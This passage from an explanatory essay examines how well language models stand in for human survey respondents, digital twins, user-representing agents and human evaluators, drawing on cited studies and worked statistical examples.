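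Whether models exaggerate or flatten differences also depends on the subject and the method. Ratto found both errors, on different topics. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, models always flattened the differences on happiness and ideology, and exaggerated them only on religious attendance and trust. The result could also change depending on whether the researchers used the models' answer probabilities or collected full answers. A company therefore can't correct a synthetic panel by shrinking all its differences by a fixed amount.

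### Answers that don't belong together

A synthetic panel can match a survey's overall results on every question and still combine answers unrealistically within individual respondents. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users want blunt answers, half want it to ask follow-up questions, and only 10% want both. If a model reproduces the first two figures but treats the preferences as independent, 25% of its simulated respondents will want both. A company might then build a chatbot that does both, expecting it to suit 25% of users rather than 10%.

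Williams and colleagues tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as a member of each group. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each retrained on one group's Reddit posts.

On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the survey for eight of the ten groups, but it did worse on the relations between questions. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of questions that had ordered answers, for people and for the models, and checked how well the two sets of correlations agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the described groups scored 0.16. Two random halves of the human survey agreed at 0.999, so noise in the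 survey can't explain the models' low scores.

The study used one small model, and larger ones may do better. Its correlations also come from the averages of ten groups rather than from individuals. As in Robinson's example of literacy among immigrants, two attitudes can be correlated across group averages without being correlated across individuals.

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) tested 28 models on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study. They measured how far a single underlying scale could account for a respondent's answers, and found that the synthetic respondents' attitudes were much more tightly connected than people's. A real voter may want both stricter immigration rules and higher taxes on the rich, but a panel with such tightly connected opinions will include too few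 of these voters, whom a campaign may be trying to win over.

### Where the results are better

Synthetic respondents are most useful for rough averages on familiar questions. *Probable but Not Valid* recommends them as a cheap first estimate before a survey, if the model is given profiles of real members of the target population. The synthetic answers were not good enough to replace even a pilot study, because other people's answers were a better guide.

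Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that a model could often tell which way national opinion leaned on partisan questions, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of President Trump as approving of him. On an unfamiliar question about whether to relax local zoning rules, the model put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't know". Errors reached 30 points for small groups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but it also published one that is less damaging to its competitors. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in 14 Senate races, while averages of real polls missed by 6.4. Part of that difference could be luck, because the comparison covers only 14 races.

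Giving a model more detail about a person doesn't reliably improve its predictions of that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy compares how often a twin matches a person's answers with how often the person repeats them. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin with 85% relative accuracy matches them 68% of the time. *Funhouse Mirrors* tested twins on 164 outcomes and found that they predicted their human counterparts only slightly better than a generic persona did, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

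Human answers can be used to improve synthetic ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used some human data to adjust the answers of 15 models, which brought them 16.3% closer to human opinion on average. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method called rectification, in which researchers use a small human sample to estimate a model's error and then subtract it.

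Suppose that a model, answering for a whole population, puts support for a rule at 62%. The researchers ask 200 randomly chosen people, and the model overstates support among those 200 by 10 points. Their corrected estimate is 52%. This removes the bias, but the correction has its own margin of error, which depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If the model wrongly predicts "yes" for 20% of the 200 people and wrongly predicts "no" for 10%, the standard error is

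√((0.30 − 0.10²)/200) ≈ 0.038.

Surveying the 200 people without the model would give a standard error of about 0.035, so the model has made the estimate slightly less precise. If it were wrong about only 8% and 2% of people, the standard error would fall to 0.022, about the same as from a survey of 500 people. Researchers can give a weak model less weight, but then it contributes little. Rectification saves money only when a model predicts individuals well, and *Probable but Not Valid* found that none of the models it tested predicted individuals better than other people's answer frequencies did.

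### Resembling a person and acting for one

All these tests measure likeness, which Pitkin called descriptive representation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also mentions a different use, in which a twin negotiates or works on someone's behalf. Such an agent has to know what its user wants, but it doesn't need to behave as the user would. For example, a shy person may want an agent that bargains hard.

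Accurate knowledge of the user isn't enough either. Suppose three neighbours send agents to decide what to do with a vacant plot, and each agent knows exactly how satisfied its user would be with each option, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Playground | Garden | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 14 |

The garden gives the highest total and leaves nobody badly off. But if Ana tells her agent to hold out for the playground, while Ben and Chloe tell theirs to reach an agreement quickly, the agents could well choose the playground. The neighbours would then get 84% of the satisfaction available (16 out of 19), even though Ben would get none. The three agents know their users equally well, but their instructions give Ana more influence than the others.

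Researchers testing agents that deliberate for people therefore need to measure how satisfied people are with the outcome, how evenly that satisfaction is shared, and how much the outcome changes when one agent's instructions change, in addition to how closely each agent matches its user. Asking users whether they are happy is not enough, because Chloe may accept the playground without knowing that her agent could have got a better deal for the group.

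Users can give an agent instructions and stop using it, which is a form of authorisation and accountability, though a weaker one if they can't see what the agent conceded on their behalf. A synthetic respondent is neither authorised by nor accountable to the people it stands in for. When a company asks a model to answer as a 40-year-old Black woman, no one in that group has given the model permission or can correct its answers.

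### A model judge in place of a panel

Whether a model can replace human evaluators depends on their job. If they applied a company's written policy, the company can compare the model's verdicts with those of its own staff, and the model doesn't need to resemble the public. If the question has a right answer, as with a drug dose, the company can check the model against known answers. The evidence about synthetic respondents matters most when the model is supposed to show what people prefer.

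Collecting more judgements from a language model does not correct its bias. Suppose that 52% of users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but the model judge favours B's longer answers and picks A only 47% of the time. After 100,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so the result looks conclusive even though it puts the wrong chatbot ahead. A random sample of 1,000 users would have a margin of about 3 points, but it would put A ahead roughly nine times in ten. *Probable but Not Valid* makes the same point about surveys, where adding synthetic respondents does not reduce a model's bias and the usual standard errors do not account for it. Meng's Big Data Paradox applies here too, and model judgements are far cheaper for a company to produce than volunteers are to recruit.

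A language model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks and generated 21 synthetic versions of it with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) explains that the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

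A biased judge can still be useful for some comparisons. If two versions of a chatbot write answers of the same length, a bias toward long answers affects both equally. But a developer who trains a model to score well with the judge will probably get longer answers whether or not users want them, much as private testing on Arena can fit a model to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

A model is least suitable as a judge when a company wants to know how different groups react. To find out whether its chatbot works for blind people, for example, a company should ask blind people. The tests by Ratto and by da Silva and colleagues suggest that a panel of synthetic evaluators would often show the wrong groups disagreeing, even if its mix of ages and ethnic groups made it look representative. The panel could also miss faults that an insider would notice, such as the boats at the Sikh temple.

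For overall preferences, a sensible compromise is to have people judge a random sample of the answers and the model judge the rest. The company can then check how closely the model's judgments match people's, overall and within each group, and whether they match better than the simple guess that every group prefers what the average person prefers. It should repeat the check when the chatbots or the topics change, since a model that judges answers about recipes well may judge answers about medical advice badly.

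The human respondents used for comparison also have to represent the population of interest. *Probable but Not Valid* used a non-random online sample, and Jahn and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific. Even a model that matched such a panel perfectly would reflect the preferences of people who take paid online studies.
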